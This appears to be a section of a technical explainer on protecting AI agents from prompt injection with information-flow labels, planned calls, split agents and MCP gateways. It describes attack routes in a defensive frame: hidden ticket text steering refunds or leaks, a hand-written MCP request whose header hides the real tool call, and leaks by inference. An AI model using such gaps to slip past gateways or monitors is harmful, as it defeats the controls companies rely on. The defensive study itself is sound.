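CaMeL's tags are a form of information-flow control, in which a program labels each piece of data and passes the label on to everything derived from it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system whose labels have two parts. One part lists who may read the data, and the other records whether it came from a trusted source.

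Under the secrecy rule, a call may send data only to people allowed to read it. Under the integrity rule, a consequential call, such as a refund, may go ahead only if no untrusted data influenced the choice of call or its arguments. A company can relax the integrity rule for particular arguments, for example by letting a ticket influence the wording of a reply but not its recipient.

When an agent combines data, the result gets the stricter label:

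| Data | Who may read it | Trusted? |
|---|---|---|
| Harrow Bikes' ticket | Staff and Harrow Bikes | No |
| Invoicing code | Staff | Yes |
| A summary of both | Staff | No |

The secrecy rule stops the assistant from sending this summary to Harrow Bikes, and the integrity rule stops the summary from triggering a refund. With the secrecy rule alone, an injected instruction could still cause a refund, as long as no data reached the wrong person. The assistant could send the code outside the company if it had just the integrity rule, but only if a trusted source told it to.

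These labels track data the agent copies or transforms, but not what an outsider can work out from the agent's actions. If the assistant writes only to customers with overdue accounts, anyone who sees that Harrow Bikes got a message can tell its account is overdue, whatever the message contains. Preventing this would mean blocking most outgoing calls after the agent has read anything confidential.

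Costa and colleagues tested the rules on AgentDojo using GPT-4o. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, but by the researchers' own count none succeeded with the checks in place. AgentDojo's automatic scoring still recorded a few successes, which they judged to be either harmless or scored incorrectly.

The labels in this test were unusually good. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks used it, so they couldn't miss a field that the attacks used. A company doesn't have a list of future attacks and has to decide for itself which fields a stranger might control.

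### Simpler ways to divide the work

A host can use a fixed plan without tracking every value. The host has the model list the necessary calls before the model reads any tickets, then refuses all others. This would stop the assistant from fetching every customer's records, but it wouldn't detect the attacker's address in the planned email. *SPA* (2026) combines a plan with information-flow labels for agents that handle a series of requests. Its quarantined model has no tools and no memory of the plan, and must answer in a fixed format.

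Developers can also use separate agents for private data and for text from outside. One agent reads tickets but has no other access. A second can see customer records and send messages, but it never reads a ticket. The first agent fills in a form with the ticket number and a type of complaint from a fixed list, and passes it to the second. A hidden paragraph in a ticket might make the first agent choose the wrong type, but the form has no space for an instruction or an address. If the developers add a free-text "summary" field, an injection can pass through it, as in boundary laundering.

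Meta's "Rule of Two", published in October 2025, helps developers decide when they need such a split. In any one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't work without supervision, such as human approval. The list resembles the lethal trifecta, but the third item here includes any change the agent makes, so the rule also covers a fraudulent refund that leaks no data. The company assistant has all three properties, so the company has to supervise it or divide its work.

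An agent limited to two of the three properties (exposure to untrusted input, access to private data and the ability to act) can still do damage. For example, an agent that can read and close tickets but has no private data might obey an instruction in a ticket to close every open complaint. The limit also has to apply to the whole session, because turning off access to tickets halfway through doesn't help if the text of a hostile one is still in the model's context.

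### What a gateway can decide

A gateway can enforce rules outside the host, and it can apply the same rules to every agent in the company. It has up to four kinds of information about a call:

| Information | A rule it allows | What the rule can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Tool name | The assistant may search tickets but not delete them | Harmful use of a permitted tool |
| Arguments | A person must approve refunds above $200 | A $40 refund for a correct charge |
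| Identity | Only the billing team may request refunds | Whether the employee wanted this refund |
| History | No outside emails after reading private records | Records the agent read through another route |

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys systems that enforce such rules. Progent checks each call's tool and arguments, and needs approval to widen its policy. ToolFence also checks where sensitive arguments came from. Rules that depend on earlier calls work only if the monitor has observed those calls, and a gateway controls only the traffic that passes through it.

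FlowSeal, described in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), uses history to control where data can go. It scans the results of tools that read data for sensitive records. When the agent tries to write or share something, FlowSeal allows it if the destination is trusted and blocks it if the destination is known to be untrusted.

Some tools read and send data in a single call, which defeats a check based only on earlier calls. *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that reads a confidential ledger and emails it to someone outside the company. A check on earlier calls would miss this leak because the agent hasn't read anything confidential yet. APPA adds information-flow labels to an MCP gateway and works out which label a call would produce before allowing it. It also checks the result before passing it to the model, in case the tool returns something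 its description didn't mention.

A gateway cannot determine from this information why the agent made a call. A $40 refund for Harrow Bikes looks the same whether the employee asked for it or a hidden paragraph prompted it. The host can judge this better because it has the employee's original request. Rostamzadeh and colleagues also point out that the host can see the tool schemas, the intended action and the system's state before anything irreversible happens.

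Some systems judge each call against the user's request. Zhou and Zhang describe one, Task Shield, which checks whether a call contributes to the user's task. They note that a relevant call isn't necessarily authorised. For example, sending Harrow Bikes' records to an outside translation service might help the assistant write a reply, but the employee may not have agreed to share them.

Hou and colleagues propose attaching a record of identity, delegation and risk to every operation. The record would help a gateway trace who delegated a call, but it could still look normal if a ticket misled the assistant.

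### Why headers and body must agree

A gateway can apply simple rules using only the headers that July's revision added to MCP requests. But the server acts on the body, so a request like this one is dangerous:

```
POST /mcp
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: search_tickets
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 43, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "send_reply", "arguments": {...}}}
```

If the gateway permits searches but not replies, it will let this request through. A server that ignored the headers would then send a reply, while the gateway's log would record a search. MCP prevents this by requiring servers to reject a mismatch.

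A misled model normally can't create this mismatch, because the MCP client writes both names from the same tool call. The rule mainly guards against someone who controls the client or has stolen a token and writes requests by hand.

A server with a bug may skip the comparison, so a company that relies on its gateway to block dangerous tools should have the gateway read the body too. The gateway has to do this anyway to enforce any rule about arguments, since the headers don't include the amount of a refund or the recipient of a reply. Clients that still use the 2025 version of MCP don't send these headers. The gateway should refuse their requests or read the body of each one, because an attacker could easily get around the rules if it let them through unchecked.

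### Who writes the policies?

One objection to these systems is that someone has to write the rules. A company with 200 tools has to decide which data each one returns, who may read it and which actions are consequential. A mistake can permit an attack or block useful work.

A system may need fewer rules than this suggests. Costa and colleagues used only three general policies for all of AgentDojo's simulated applications, though they still had to label the data. APPA lets a company start with unlabelled tools. It treats their results as "unknown" and lets them through until a sensitive call depends on them. An approved component must then supply a label, or APPA blocks the call.

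A language model can also draft rules from a request or a policy document, but Zhou and Zhang warn that the rules are correct only if they preserve the original restriction. CaMeLoT reduces this risk for rules taken from the user's request by making the model choose from fixed forms, such as "A must happen before B". Ordinary code then checks that the tools exist and builds the rule. This catches malformed rules, but not rules the model omitted.

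### Do labels spread until nothing is allowed?

Labels only ever get stricter as an agent combines data. Once the assistant has read one ticket, everything its model writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and a strict policy could block refunds for the rest of the session. Costa and colleagues measured the effect with no attacks present:

| Application | Tasks completed without checks | With checks, ordinary agent | With checks, FIDES |
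|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

FIDES recovers some of the lost tasks by storing untrusted results in variables, so they don't affect the label of the main conversation. If the plan depends on what a ticket contains, FIDES can have a quarantined model answer a narrow question with "yes" or "no", which leaves almost no room for injected instructions in the answer.

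FIDES did worse on travel because the policies already let an ordinary agent use many of the tools and because GPT-4o had trouble working with variables. With the stronger o1 model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Both models are now old, so the loss may be larger or smaller today.

APPA reads a ticket in a temporary copy of the conversation. The copy returns a few values in a fixed format, such as a ticket number and a severity level, and APPA discards the rest. If the company trusts such values, the main conversation keeps its original label. This requires a host that can control the model's context, because a gateway alone can't create the copy. When APPA blocks a call, it also sends the agent the conditions for allowing it, such as a manager's approval. The approval allows only that exact call, once.

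These features account for much of APPA's usefulness. In a benchmark of 20 long business tasks, an agent protected by APPA and running GPT-5.6 Luna completed 176 of 200 attempts (88%). Its completion rate fell to 56.5% without the temporary copies and to 35.0% without the suggested remedies. Unprotected agents completed 90.0–92.5% of attempts, but attacks against them succeeded in 30.0–39.5%.

Across this benchmark and another, none of the 1,320 attack attempts succeeded with APPA. A true success rate above about 0.2% would be unlikely if the attempts were independent, but they reuse just 44 task designs. APPA also far outperformed two versions of FIDES on the business tasks. Kravchenko and colleagues set up those versions themselves, without several of the rules the tasks were designed to test, so this isn't a fair comparison of the two designs.

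### Which tasks resist a fixed plan?

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the plan depends on the data. By their percentages, 26 of the 97 tasks need only a fixed series of calls. Another 51 also need a model to process some text, such as an email to summarise, but the series of calls is still fixed. In the remaining 20, the agent has to read the data before it can decide what to do.

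Some of those 20 can be handled by asking the quarantined model a narrow question. If the user wants a calendar entry for any meeting proposed by email, the model can report whether an email proposes a meeting and then extract the details. When the choice is wider, the model can pick from a list of permitted actions. The company could let a ticket lead only to resending a receipt or alerting a manager. A hostile ticket could still cause the wrong choice from that list.

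Other tasks can't be made safe this way. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and Costa and colleagues consider it correct that FIDES blocks most of them. If an employee tells the assistant to do whatever the Harrow Bikes ticket asks, the ticket's author decides what the assistant does. A label can't distinguish that author's genuine requests from harmful ones, so a person has to approve the resulting actions.

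Stronger models should lose less on tasks that suit a plan, because they write better plans. The smaller losses for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 fit this, but a better planner still has no access to data that CaMeL hides from it.

### What label should a remote agent's answer get?

The billing agent could attach a label to its refund statement, but the company can't check that the label is correct. The safest approach is for the company's host to ignore the label and treat everything from the billing agent as untrusted. The assistant can then report the refund to the employee, but the statement can't trigger another payment without approval.

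A fixed reply format also helps. The host could accept only an amount and a status from a short list, so that the billing agent couldn't slip an instruction into its reply. As Kravchenko and colleagues say of APPA's version, this restricts the form of an answer but doesn't make it true.

Multi-CaMeL can carry labels from one agent to the next, but only if both agents run its interpreter. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it in systems where they controlled every agent. The payments firm would have to adopt the same software, and A2A gives the company no way to confirm that the firm has done so. The host can still apply the secrecy rule before it sends a task, for example by sending the payments firm Harrow Bikes' charges but not Harrow's correspondence.
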